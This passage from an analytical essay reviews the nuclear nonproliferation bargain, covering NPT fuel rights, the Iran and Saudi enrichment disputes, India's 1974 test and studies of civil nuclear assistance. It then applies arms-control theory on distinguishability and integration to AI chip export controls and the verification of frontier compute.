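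The failed amendments therefore do not fully support either side. Delegations declined to add a right to the whole fuel cycle, but they also left out a ban on fuel-making, and they signed after one of the two main drafters had told them that safeguarded enrichment was allowed. The most natural reading is that a state in good standing may enrich under inspection but can lose that standing. As Goodman puts it, work under safeguards is presumed peaceful, and a state forfeits that presumption by diverting material or building in secret. Ford's waiver argument explains why a state that cheats cannot use Article IV as a defense, but it does not show that an honest state has waived any rights.

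Ford's argument that suppliers have no duty to supply is much stronger. Several countries proposed amendments obliging suppliers to provide nuclear fuel, but the negotiators adopted none of them. The United States made clear that the commitment to facilitate exchange would not override its export controls or compel anyone to sell. Ford also points out that suppliers need to be able to refuse, because otherwise they might have to breach Article I by assisting a customer they suspected of building a bomb. Even if Joyner is right that a state may enrich, it does not follow that others must help. Non-nuclear-weapon states thus received the freedom to develop the technology and a rather vague promise of cooperation, but what they could obtain depended on the suppliers.

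### Reactors and fuel instead of fuel plants

American help began well before the treaty. Under Atoms for Peace, the United States supplied other countries with training, enriched fuel and research reactors, which produce neutrons for experiments and medical isotopes rather than generating electricity. Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, opened a school for foreign nuclear engineers in 1955. Iran signed a cooperation agreement with Washington in the 1950s and in 1967 started up an American research reactor in Tehran that ran on uranium enriched to about 93%. In these early years, the United States took little care to separate reactor fuel from bomb material, and it sent small quantities of bomb material abroad.

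For power reactors, the United States relied on selling fuel. Sokolski and Squassoni recount that its Atomic Energy Commission expected to monopolise the world market for enriched uranium and keep the production methods secret. But enrichment and reprocessing technology began to spread in the 1950s, and the monopoly was gone by the 1970s. The United States then made exceptions for friendly countries. In the early 1980s it authorised Japan to separate plutonium from American-supplied fuel, and later extended this permission to the members of Euratom, the European nuclear community. It also accepted commercial enrichment in Europe, and fuel-making in Argentina and Brazil once it had headed off their work on weapons.

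American companies can export reactors and fuel only if the United States has an agreement with the buyer's government under section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that campaigns for tighter nuclear controls, the partner country must keep everything it receives under safeguards permanently and, if it is a non-nuclear-weapon state, accept safeguards on its whole nuclear programme. It needs American consent before it enriches or reprocesses material covered by the agreement. If it explodes a nuclear device made with that material, the United States may demand the return of what it exported.

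The United Arab Emirates (UAE) accepted stricter terms in 2009 and permanently gave up enrichment and reprocessing. South Korean companies have since built four large power reactors there, at Barakah. The Emirati programme is the clearest working example of separating civilian benefit from military capability, because it generates substantial nuclear electricity and the country has no plant that could make bomb material.

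People in the field call the Emirati terms the "gold standard", but few countries have accepted them. Of the 26 section 123 agreements in force, only those with the UAE and Taiwan meet that standard (Menton, 2026, *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*). Most other countries buy their fuel anyway, because buying costs less than making it. Suppliers have commercial reasons to encourage this. The Arms Control Association notes that Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, prefers to sell reactors with fuel contracts that last for the life of the plant.

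A country that depends on imported fuel still has to worry that a supplier will cut it off. Iran owned part of the enrichment company Eurodif, received no enriched uranium from it after the 1979 revolution, and has cited the episode ever since as a reason to enrich for itself. In 2004 President Bush proposed guaranteeing reactor fuel to countries that renounced enrichment and reprocessing. According to Goodman, some governments suspected that the proposal was an attempt to take away their rights.

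The IAEA designed its own guarantee, a fuel bank, to avoid that objection. A country does not have to renounce enrichment to use the bank, but it must have lost its normal supply in exceptional circumstances, be unable to buy elsewhere, and have no unresolved safeguards problem with the agency. The bank is at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen in eastern Kazakhstan and took its first delivery in October 2019. Donors contributed about $150 million, a third of it from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity. The bank can hold up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about enough for the first core of one large reactor.

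Those conditions are sensible, but they limit what the bank can do. It could help a country in good standing through a dispute with one supplier. It could not help a country that most suppliers are boycotting over suspected weapons work, even though such a country has the strongest motive to build its own plant. The bank's single core of fuel would also do little if several countries lost their supplies at once.

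The promise of exchange has also produced a good deal of technical aid beyond reactors and fuel. The IAEA spent $2.5 million on such aid in 1968 and $156 million in 2024. Goodman calculates that this rise is about 50% larger than growth in prices, population and IAEA membership can explain. The money pays for uses such as radiotherapy for cancer and the release of radiation-sterilized insects to suppress pests such as the screwworm. Nearly all countries have such uses, while 31 have nuclear power, up from six in 1968. $156 million is a small sum to share among more than a hundred recipients, and Goodman says that most cooperation takes place through agreements between governments and contracts between companies. He sees little empirical evidence for developing countries' frequent complaint that export controls have infringed their rights.

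### The claims to enrichment in late 2026

Iran has argued harder than any other country for a right to enrich uranium. In 2003 the IAEA confirmed that Iran was doing undeclared nuclear work, and in 2005 the agency's board found it in breach of its safeguards obligations. UN sanctions followed. Under a 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran kept its enrichment programme but capped enrichment at 3.67%. President Trump took the United States out of the agreement in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60%, at which point nearly all the work of reaching weapons grade is done.

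Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a law passed the next month, according to Xinhua's *Iran's atomic chief says nuclear talks not authorized by supreme leader* (2026). The two countries attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and a ceasefire began on 8 April.

On 18 June, Iran and the United States signed a memorandum to end the war, but it did not settle whether Iran has a right to enrich uranium. Today.az's *US-Iran interim accord links nuclear curbs to economic revival* (2026) quotes the text released by American officials, which set "down-blending on site", or dilution, under IAEA supervision as the minimum treatment for Iran's enriched uranium. Dilution is a limited concession if Iran keeps or rebuilds its centrifuges, because the diluted uranium retains most of the enrichment work. Whether Iran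 will have working enrichment plants matters more, and the memorandum gave the two governments 60 days to negotiate a full agreement on the nuclear programme.

They missed the 17 August deadline. In November, Iran's foreign ministry ruled out suspending or reducing enrichment to get a deal, according to Sputnik's *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026). The same month, the country's top security official repeated that its enriched uranium would not go abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. Diplomatic sources cited in Higashi's *An Iran-US deal is still possible* (2026) said the United States wanted a single comprehensive settlement, including the return of inspectors and the disposal of the highly enriched uranium, while Iran wanted to proceed in stages. On 5 December, Iran's foreign minister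 was still offering the June memorandum as a basis for talks, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026).

Iran has a weaker claim to enrich uranium than a state with a clean record, because permission to enrich depends on inspection and Iran has concealed nuclear work and shut inspectors out. Whether the attacks on Iran were lawful is a separate question under the law on the use of force.

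The United States opposes enrichment in Iran but has opened a possible route to it for Saudi Arabia, which does not yet have a power reactor. The two governments signed a section 123 agreement in July 2026. Davenport's *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (2026) reports that the Trump administration sent it to Congress on 24 August. As of 3 December, AGSI expected the agreement to take effect later that month (*Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026).

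Under the agreement, Saudi Arabia could enrich uranium to 5% after a two-year joint study if both governments consent in writing, and to 20% after a further study. The Arms Control Association describes press reports of a "black box" plant, which Americans would build and run without giving Saudi staff access to the centrifuges. The association doubts that the technology would stay off limits, since Saudi regulators would need some information about the plant and the Saudi government could seize it if relations broke down. The association also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Saudi Arabia could pursue enrichment alone or with another supplier after ten years if the study recommended against an American plant. The United States has never transferred enrichment technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state.

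The other dispute is over inspection. After Iraq and North Korea exposed gaps in ordinary safeguards, the IAEA finalised the Additional Protocol in 1997. It lets inspectors visit places that support a nuclear programme but hold no nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops, and follow up signs of undeclared work. About 144 states have ratified one. Saudi Arabia has not, and the agreement does not require it to. Under a bilateral arrangement, IAEA inspectors can visit at 24 hours' notice, but only sites where the two countries cooperate. They apparently have no right to visit undeclared sites. These limits matter more because the crown prince said in 2018 that, should Iran develop a bomb, "we will follow suit as soon as possible".

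Supporters reply that almost nobody meets the gold standard, and that Russia or China would otherwise sell the reactors and ask for fewer assurances. Menton accepts the first point and part of the second, but notes that neither Russia nor China has shown much interest in giving customers enrichment plants. The threat of competition is therefore a better argument for selling Saudi Arabia reactors than for offering it enrichment. Menton also suspects the study may only postpone the decision. Even the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, has said there is no near-term reason to enrich in a country without a reactor.

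The concession could still spread to other countries. The UAE's agreement permits revision if the United States gives a neighbour more permissive terms, and Washington has already signalled that it is open to enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. The day after the signing was complete, President Trump announced that approval of the Saudi agreement depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. This condition is unrelated to nuclear weapons and does not appear in the agreement's text. Suppliers have wide discretion under Article IV and can use it for purposes other than nonproliferation.

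The parties to the NPT could have clarified some of this at their review conference in New York, but it ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) identifies the main obstacle as a sentence in the final draft: "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the American delegation insisted on the sentence. Iran rejected it and objected that the drafters had dropped earlier language condemning the attacks on its safeguarded facilities.

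The sentence nearly repeats Article II's existing ban, but it singles out one country, and its "never" makes no allowance for the treaty's withdrawal clause. Delegates who could not agree on that had little prospect of agreeing on what Article IV says about fuel. Goodman had observed before the conference that only text quoting the treaty without elaboration could win consensus on peaceful-use rights. The existing obligations remain in force, as a senior UN official stressed in the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), and the next conference will not meet until 2031.

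### How India used a research reactor

The best-known failure of peaceful supply took place outside the NPT. In 1956 Canada agreed to provide India with a research reactor, later called CIRUS, largely as development aid. The United States sold the heavy water that slowed its neutrons, and over the following years more than a thousand Indian scientists and engineers trained at American laboratories. CIRUS started up in 1960, ran on natural uranium, and produced 40 megawatts of heat but no electricity. A reactor of this type and size can make roughly 10 kg of weapons-grade plutonium a year.

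India promised Canada that it would use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the contract did not provide for inspections. The IAEA did not exist until the following year, and India could make its own fuel, which weakened any control Canada might have had as a fuel supplier. India extracted the plutonium using the reprocessing plant from its civilian breeder programme.

On 18 May 1974, Indian scientists exploded a device containing plutonium from CIRUS beneath the desert at Pokhran, in Rajasthan. The government called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and denied breaking its word. This was more plausible then than it sounds now, because American and Soviet engineers had both studied nuclear explosives for digging canals and releasing natural gas, and Article V of the NPT promises non-nuclear-weapon states the benefits of such explosions. But a peaceful nuclear explosive is physically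 much the same as a bomb. Canada had warned India in 1971 that it would reconsider its cooperation if India carried out an explosion, and it cut off nuclear assistance soon after the test.

Other exporters also responded, establishing the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1974 and publishing common export guidelines in 1977. The guidelines, which are not legally binding, now cover equipment with both nuclear and non-nuclear uses and place stricter controls on enrichment and reprocessing. Since 2011 they have also called for recipients to have an Additional Protocol, or a comparable regional arrangement, before a member supplies either technology. In 1978 the US Congress required non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards on their entire programmes as a condition of American nuclear exports. India refused, and the United States stopped fuelling the Tarapur power station, which American companies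 had built. France took over the supply in 1982.

India's case shows that civilian assistance can contribute directly to a bomb. It is poor evidence about the bargain that the UAE accepted, because it lacked almost every protection in that bargain. The CIRUS reactor was well suited to making weapons plutonium and had no inspectors, and India had its own fuel and a reprocessing plant. The training that Indian engineers received is harder to dismiss as evidence, because later safeguards could not undo what they had learned. The punishment did not last. The United States agreed to resume civilian nuclear trade with India in an arrangement completed in 2008, although India remained outside the NPT. According to the Arms Control Association, no American company has sold India a reactor since.

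### What the studies of civilian assistance found

Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) is the main statistical case that India was typical. Fuhrmann compiled more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation, signed between 1950 and 2000, and compared countries that received help with those that did not. Recipients were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced a military threat. He also included case studies of India and South Africa. He argues that assistance makes a future bomb cheaper and quicker to build, so a government that later feels threatened is more tempted to try.

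In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that countries receiving technical assistance related to the fuel cycle from the IAEA itself were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The result is uncomfortable for the agency, but it applies only to that part of its aid, not to radiotherapy or pest control.

The political scientist Nicholas Miller reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He found that countries operating or building nuclear power reactors had not been significantly more likely than others to pursue nuclear weapons. Among countries with weapons programmes, those that were also operating or building power reactors had not been significantly more likely to acquire a bomb.

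Miller accepts that reactors and trained staff make a bomb technically easier to build, but identifies two political effects that counter this. A power programme attracts attention because it requires regular foreign purchases, gives intelligence agencies visible sites and people to watch, and usually brings safeguards. It also makes sanctions more harmful to a country that depends on foreign suppliers. Governments that feared proliferation deliberately created much of this pressure, so Miller calls the old prediction that nuclear energy would spread the bomb a partly self-defeating prophecy.

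Jacques Hymans argued that assistance can even slow a weapons programme. In *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2011), he studied Yugoslavia, whose leader, Josip Broz Tito, wanted the option of a bomb and whose scientists received considerable foreign help. This cooperation gave them contacts, travel and better careers elsewhere, and drew talent away from a badly managed national programme. A study of one country cannot establish how often assistance backfires, but this one shows that counting agreements can overstate what the recipient gained, because equipment and training are of limited use to a state that cannot keep or organise its experts.

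These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Fuhrmann measured assistance, including research reactors and training as well as help with electricity, while Miller looked at whether a country had a power programme. India counts as a recipient of assistance from the 1950s, but as a country with an energy programme only from the following decade, when it began building power reactors, and the plutonium came from its research reactor. Miller lists Brown and Kaplow's work among the studies that often found a surprisingly weak association between energy programmes and weapons, although its main finding is that fuel-cycle aid is dangerous. According to Miller's survey of the literature, Matthew Kroenig also found that countries that received "sensitive" assistance were more likely to seek or obtain the bomb.

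The outcome a study measures also matters. Starting a weapons programme is a political decision, while finishing one also requires technical ability. Reactors might provide that ability without creating any desire for a bomb, or they might give a determined government a respectable reason to import equipment it already wanted. In the second case, civilian technology would affect how many countries succeed but not how many start, so a study that measured only pursuit would miss the effect.

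Selection effects are the hardest problem, and they bias the results in different directions. A government that already wants a bomb may seek civilian agreements as cover. The agreements would then predict weapons programmes without causing them, and Fuhrmann's results would exaggerate the danger. Suppliers may also refuse countries they distrust, which would make assistance look safer than it would be if they sold to everyone. Countries with power reactors tend to be richer and more dependent on trade, and may have less desire for a bomb to begin with, which could explain part of Miller's reassuring result. In his second comparison, governments that begin a weapons programme despite the scrutiny attached to nuclear power may be unusually determined, and are hard to compare with those that begin one without that scrutiny.

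All of the statistical studies also rely on very few cases. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and not many others have seriously tried to get them. With so few weapons programmes to study, an analysis can miss a real effect and find no significant difference. A large relative effect can also be small in absolute terms. If a country had a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, assistance that tripled the risk would raise it to three in a thousand.

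Simple counts support Miller on power reactors. Of the 31 countries that generate nuclear electricity, 24 have no nuclear weapons, while Israel and North Korea have weapons but no nuclear power stations. These counts cannot show what the 24 would have done without reactors, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that nuclear power usually leads to nuclear weapons. Miller also cites Fred McGoldrick, who observed that most nuclear-armed states got their weapons through dedicated military programmes, illicit purchases and deliberate help from states that already had them.

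The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of the claim that states can separate civilian nuclear technology from military uses. Power reactors with foreign fuel and inspections appear to have spread weapons very little. Help with making fuel carries more risk, and so may general training and research reactors, though it is hard to say how much of that association is causal. Miller's result also depends on the restraints he describes. He cites research suggesting that competition can lead suppliers to keep lowering their export standards. If exporters drop inspection requirements to win a reactor contract, the record of closely watched power programmes becomes a less reliable guide to how their customers will behave.

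## Telling civilian from military use, and how widely each technology is used

Inspected power reactors appear to have contributed very little to the spread of nuclear weapons, although the plants that make their fuel can serve a bomb programme just as well. The usual label, "dual use", does not explain how governments limited that spread. In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out that almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, yet states have agreed to limit some weapons and failed to limit others. They replace the label with two properties, distinguishability (how easily civilian use can be told from military use) and integration (how widely the technology is used), and test whether these predict which agreements succeed.

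They start with a conflict over information. Rival states that agree to limit a weapon need to detect cheating, which may require inspections, but inspectors may also learn things that help their own government in a war or in trade. Inspectors need to see more when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart (low distinguishability), and they learn more about other things in the process when the technology is widely used (high integration).

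### What the two properties measure

Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by four attributes:

- Physical properties: whether the military version looks different. Battleships had heavy guns and armour that no cargo ship carried, whereas some biological agents with both peaceful and lethal uses are microscopic.
- Development pathway: whether makers of the military version need different equipment and techniques. If they don't, a state can do most of the work under a civilian name.
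- Doctrine and deployment: whether armed forces use the technology in visibly different places or ways. By the 1970s, American and Soviet nuclear missiles stood in underground silos, while rockets for space exploration still left from open launch pads.
- Speed of conversion: how quickly an owner could turn the civilian version into a weapon. A pickup truck can carry a machine gun after a few modifications. The railway guns of the First World War needed specially built wagons to absorb the recoil.

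Integration depends on how many jobs a technology does and how much each additional unit costs, since cheap technologies spread further. Vaynman and Volpe score it separately for the armed forces and the civilian economy. Armies use armoured vehicles widely, but the vehicles have few civilian uses beyond secure transport. Inspectors checking that a civilian drone factory was not making armed drones would also see how the country might mass-produce other military drones in wartime, and perhaps a commercial power system worth copying.

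### What happened to 24 technologies

Vaynman and Volpe applied these scores to 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves in the modern era. Some technologies changed over time, so the data set contains 29 episodes.

| Combination | Episodes | Example | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable and niche | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970 | American–Soviet limits on missiles |
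| Indistinguishable and niche | 6 | Nuclear technology | The NPT, with intrusive inspections |
| Distinguishable and widespread | 16 | Naval vessels | Limits on warships in 1922 and 1930, without inspections |
| Indistinguishable and widespread | 5 | Space technology since 1970 | Three failed attempts to ban anti-satellite weapons |

The five episodes in the last row cover space technology, cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles and modern biotechnology. They produced only one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of widespread use and hard-to-distinguish civilian and military versions a "dead zone" for arms control. Many of the sixteen episodes with widespread but distinguishable technologies produced agreements, so widespread use alone does not prevent one. For example, states could count battleships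 from a distance, so they did not need to let anyone into their shipyards.

The most persuasive evidence comes from rockets and satellites, because the same two governments negotiated over both. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as its missiles, so American officials demanded inspections of both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s space rockets and missiles had diverged, the Americans dropped the demand, and the superpowers agreed on limits.

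Civilian and military spacecraft became harder to tell apart over time. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union joined a treaty banning nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, and American officials were confident that they could verify it with their own intelligence. Later spacecraft could approach a satellite either to repair it or to sabotage it. When talks on anti-satellite weapons began in 1978, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the American Space Shuttle to be counted as an anti-satellite weapon. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify and that inspections might disclose too much. Worsening relations do not fully explain the failure of the talks, since the superpowers signed another missile agreement in June 1979 while the satellite talks were going badly.

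The other evidence is weaker. It covers only five episodes, and motor vehicles are a poor test because governments had little reason to want a treaty on them. Vaynman and Volpe also did the scoring themselves, and knowing that talks had failed may have made them more likely to judge a technology "indistinguishable". Their findings support the mechanism, which appears in the negotiating records, better than they support any precise rate of success.

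### Why states let inspectors into nuclear plants

Vaynman and Volpe score the civilian and military uses of nuclear technology as indistinguishable since 1945, whereas Klyman and Piliero claim that civil and military nuclear programmes are sharply distinct. They disagree largely because they draw the boundary of the technology in different places. Vaynman and Volpe include the production of fissile material, while Klyman and Piliero have in mind a power station whose owner buys fuel abroad. American officials who prepared the NPT shared Vaynman and Volpe's more pessimistic view. One wrote in 1967 that governments could often locate nuclear facilities on their own, but "what goes on in those facilities is usually impossible to determine without inspection".

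Vaynman and Volpe argue that states accept nuclear inspections because the technology is narrow. Nuclear plants make electricity, explosives and isotopes. They are expensive and usually stand apart from other industry. An inspector could learn everything about a country's reactors and still know little about its army. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal nuclear industrial secrets, but they did not mention a wider military danger. They also saw an advantage in showing Moscow that they were not building a bomb. President Johnson tried to ease similar worries about industrial espionage by offering to open American civilian plants to the same inspections.

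Other historians emphasise pressure from the superpowers or the concessions that non-nuclear-weapon states won in return for joining. Vaynman and Volpe do not dispute these causes, but they claim that such bargains were feasible because inspection carried a tolerable risk.

If they are right, step 1 of the argument against nuclear-style AI restrictions is weaker than it looks, and so is the contrast between nuclear technology and AI that rests on it. States never had a clear line between civilian and military fuel-making, and relied instead on close inspection of a small industry. The more important difference would then be integration, or how much of an economy and its armed forces a restriction affects.

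Vaynman and Volpe tested how integration affects the risk of letting inspectors in. They did not test its effect on the loss from exclusion in step 4. That loss also tends to rise with widespread use, but it depends heavily on substitutes.

A technology can be widespread in the civilian economy and still be open to inspection, even when its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. Chemical plants supply many sectors of the economy, while chemical weapons have only a few specialised military uses. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention provides for inspections, although companies pressed for limits on them to protect trade secrets. This fits Vaynman and Volpe's assumption that governments guard military secrets more closely than commercial ones. The prospects for an AI agreement may therefore depend more on how heavily armed forces come to rely on the technology than on how many businesses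 use it.

### Where AI and its chips fit

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be widely used and its military uses to be indistinguishable from its civilian ones. They argue that any sign of a system's military purpose would lie deep in its code, and that governments would refuse to reveal that code because related systems would be running throughout their armed forces and economies. Like Klyman and Piliero, they suggest regulating behaviour instead of capability, but they acknowledge that other states could then respond only after the damage was done.

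AI is not among the 24 technologies, so the forecast for AI is an extrapolation from satellites, drones and a few other weapons. Vaynman and Volpe limited the data set to weapons and the platforms that carry them, leaving out components and general enabling technologies. In their online appendix, they briefly score semiconductors and high-performance computers as indistinguishable and widespread, but explain that including such cases would have made their theory look better supported than it was. States had little to gain from limiting these technologies together, so the lack of agreements is weak evidence about whether agreements were possible.

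Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in their June 2025 essay for AI Frontiers. They see three differences between the technologies. AI is more general, or more integrated in Vaynman and Volpe's terms, whereas nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI is also less excludable, meaning that it is harder for suppliers to keep others from getting it. Finally, AI's strategic value increases by degrees, whereas even an old, crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position.

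The claim about excludability is the most debatable. Horowitz and Kahn say that AI has no input equivalent to plutonium or enriched uranium, but they also describe a chip industry in which one company dominates advanced manufacturing and depends on machines from one other company. They argue that this control is incomplete and will not last, because smugglers move chips, Chinese companies have strong incentives to catch up, and better algorithms reduce the need for hardware. They accept that export controls can gain time. Their argument therefore concerns how long chips remain excludable, and a temporary restriction may still be worthwhile if the danger is near.

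AI's value is a matter of degree, so a state kept from the best chips still has AI, only less of it or a worse version, whereas a state kept from its first bomb has no bomb. Denial therefore achieves less in AI, but even a partly evaded restriction can still have some effect. The civilian loss from restrictions also varies by degree. Horowitz and Kahn call superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, an ambiguous and unproven concept, but they allow that it might give its creator a lasting advantage and so make AI all-or-nothing, like the bomb.

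The most careful comparison of compute with uranium is in an appendix to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry and colleagues, 2024). Sastry and colleagues compare enrichment, which turns uranium into a low- or high-enriched product, with training, which turns computation into a model below or above some level of capability. Both processes are slow, expensive and open to monitoring. They note, however, that a chip is more like a single centrifuge than like uranium, because it is where the processing happens. A data centre is more like an enrichment plant, and data is the material going through it.

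Nuclear inspectors can measure the enrichment of uranium leaving a centrifuge plant, and a level of 90% is strong evidence of a military purpose. Nobody can take a comparable measurement of a trained model. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that enriched uranium has fewer likely uses than a highly capable model. They add that chips are not radioactive, so border officials cannot detect them the way they detect nuclear material.

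Their most serious reservation concerns model weights. Instructions for making a bomb are of limited use without fissile material, but published weights let a person with moderate expertise skip training and the enormous compute it requires. It is as if enriched uranium could be copied for free. Chip controls can limit who trains a leading model, but once its weights are public, the controls restrict only how many copies people can run and how quickly.

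### Whether a different comparison is still useful

Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University thinks that critics of the nuclear analogy overlook much of its value. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), she reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many do not propose copying nuclear institutions. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence to describe rivalry over AI more precisely. Others look for mistakes to avoid. They cite the failure of the Baruch Plan, for example, as a warning against proposals that would lock in one country's lead. Still others use nuclear history to make radical ideas discussable, since governments once seriously considered the international authority proposed in 1946. Hatz argues that learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful.

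This is a fair answer to anyone who rejects the comparison only because the technologies differ. Vaynman and Volpe's work is a good example because it identifies which difference matters and why. But the review cannot show that the 43 works drew the right lessons. Hatz included only works that used nuclear cases to make recommendations about AI, so writers who considered the analogy and abandoned it were unlikely to appear. And if a failed parallel also counts as a lesson, almost any comparison will seem useful. Supporters of chip controls need a stronger argument than this, because they want to transfer an actual policy.

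Vaynman and Volpe's theory is about agreements, while the American chip controls are mostly unilateral. They do count export-control groups such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree to give up certain sales, as agreements. But the Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech*, a 2024 policy brief, found no widely accepted multilateral arrangement that explicitly listed advanced AI or its compute as dual-use. The United States can refuse a sale without China's consent and without opening its own data centres to Chinese inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that cooperation might be unnecessary if strong export controls and very strong security for model weights preserved the American lead.

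One-sided controls avoid the problem of disclosure, but it is still hard to tell civilian from military use. After the First World War, the victors could inspect German industry without Germany's consent. Their inspectors were told to separate general machinery from machinery for making arms, but many of the country's 7,000 factories could produce both civilian goods and arms. The company Rhein-Metall disguised its artillery production as railway work. The inspectors left much of the machinery in place and had to keep returning without warning.

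A chip exporter faces the same difficulty with less access. If it cannot tell what a buyer will do with the chips, it can sell and accept some military use, or refuse and stop the civilian use as well. Low distinguishability thus leads to the economic losses in step 3. High integration makes governments reluctant to admit inspectors under an agreement, and it means that a one-sided ban deprives the excluded country of civilian benefits.

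### Frontier training as a possible niche

The forecast that AI will be widespread treats it as a single technology. Vaynman and Volpe defined nuclear technology more narrowly, around fissile material rather than every use of radiation in hospitals and industry. If a regulator defined AI as narrowly, around frontier training (the very large runs that produce the most capable models), it might look more like nuclear technology.

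Few organisations can afford such runs. Sastry and colleagues cite a projection that, if past trends continued, training a leading model would cost about 2.2% of American GDP in 2032, close to the annual cost of the Apollo programme. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes high barriers to entry at the frontier, but lower and falling barriers to reproducing and using existing capabilities. The sites are also conspicuous. Belfield gives the example of a 960-megawatt data-centre campus beside a nuclear power station, and argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that outsiders can detect and monitor both.

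*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out a scheme that covers only large-scale compute. A government would show that permitted activities accounted for all its use of that compute, leaving no capacity for a forbidden project. The scheme's designers judge this less intrusive than tracking other resources, such as electricity or algorithms. It resembles nuclear material accounting, and inspectors would not need to understand every model a country builds.

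Frontier AI training usually shares a building with other work. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* applies Vaynman and Volpe's framework and concludes that frontier compute "sits uneasily between the cases". A training cluster is a large industrial installation with a concentrated supply chain, but it may also serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector checking one training run could come close to all of these. Sastry and colleagues think that, with current techniques, monitoring what the chips are computing would probably be too intrusive for states to accept from one another.

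The models trained on the cluster are also widely used. So is a reactor's electricity, but it gives its users none of the reactor's military potential, whereas a trained model may carry its military uses along with its civilian ones. Armed forces are adopting these models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes partnerships between defence contractors and leading AI companies, and predicts that frontier models will augment existing military tools. As armed forces adopt more of these models, inspecting frontier training would reveal more about a country's forces.

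Governments could make inspection easier by keeping the largest training runs in dedicated facilities, away from military and commercial work. Rockets became easier to tell apart once their owners built and based them differently, so distinguishability is partly a choice. Hickey (2024) makes a related argument in *The GPT Dilemma* for designing rules and systems that separate civilian from military uses of large general-purpose models. However, dedicated facilities would prevent companies from moving chips freely between training models and serving customers.

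Few organisations can therefore do frontier training, but the places where it happens and the uses of its products are not yet as limited. Treating frontier training as a separate category is still useful for judging restrictions, because a limit on the largest training runs would directly affect far fewer organisations than a ban on advanced chips. The Centre for Future Generations notes that several American universities have 100 to 300 of Nvidia's H100 chips for research. It is concerned about large accumulations, and suggests that treating every such chip as dual-use may be an overreaction. An exporter that shares this concern needs rules that can distinguish a laboratory's order from purchases for a frontier cluster, even when a buyer assembles the cluster from many small orders.

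## Limiting AI chips by performance, quantity and customer

US export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations it can perform in a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP.

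This figure does not depend on what the chip is calculating. A government that wants to supply hospitals but not armies has to use a proxy for purpose, such as the speed of each chip, the number of chips in one place, the customer's identity or how the chips connect to each other.

### Slower chips

The first US limits, set in October 2022, covered chips that both reached 4,800 TPP and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia kept selling to China by making the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips that calculated at full speed but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 the US government dropped the exchange-speed test, so a fast chip needed a licence however slowly it exchanged data. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, said in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it aimed to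 restrict technologies that China could use to modernise its military. The new rule exempted chips for consumer products and required notice of some sales just below the limit, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023).

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368 TPP. That was about 15% of the H100's score and just under the 2,400 threshold for a lower tier of controls. But its memory was faster, delivering 4,000 gigabytes a second compared with the H100's 3,350.

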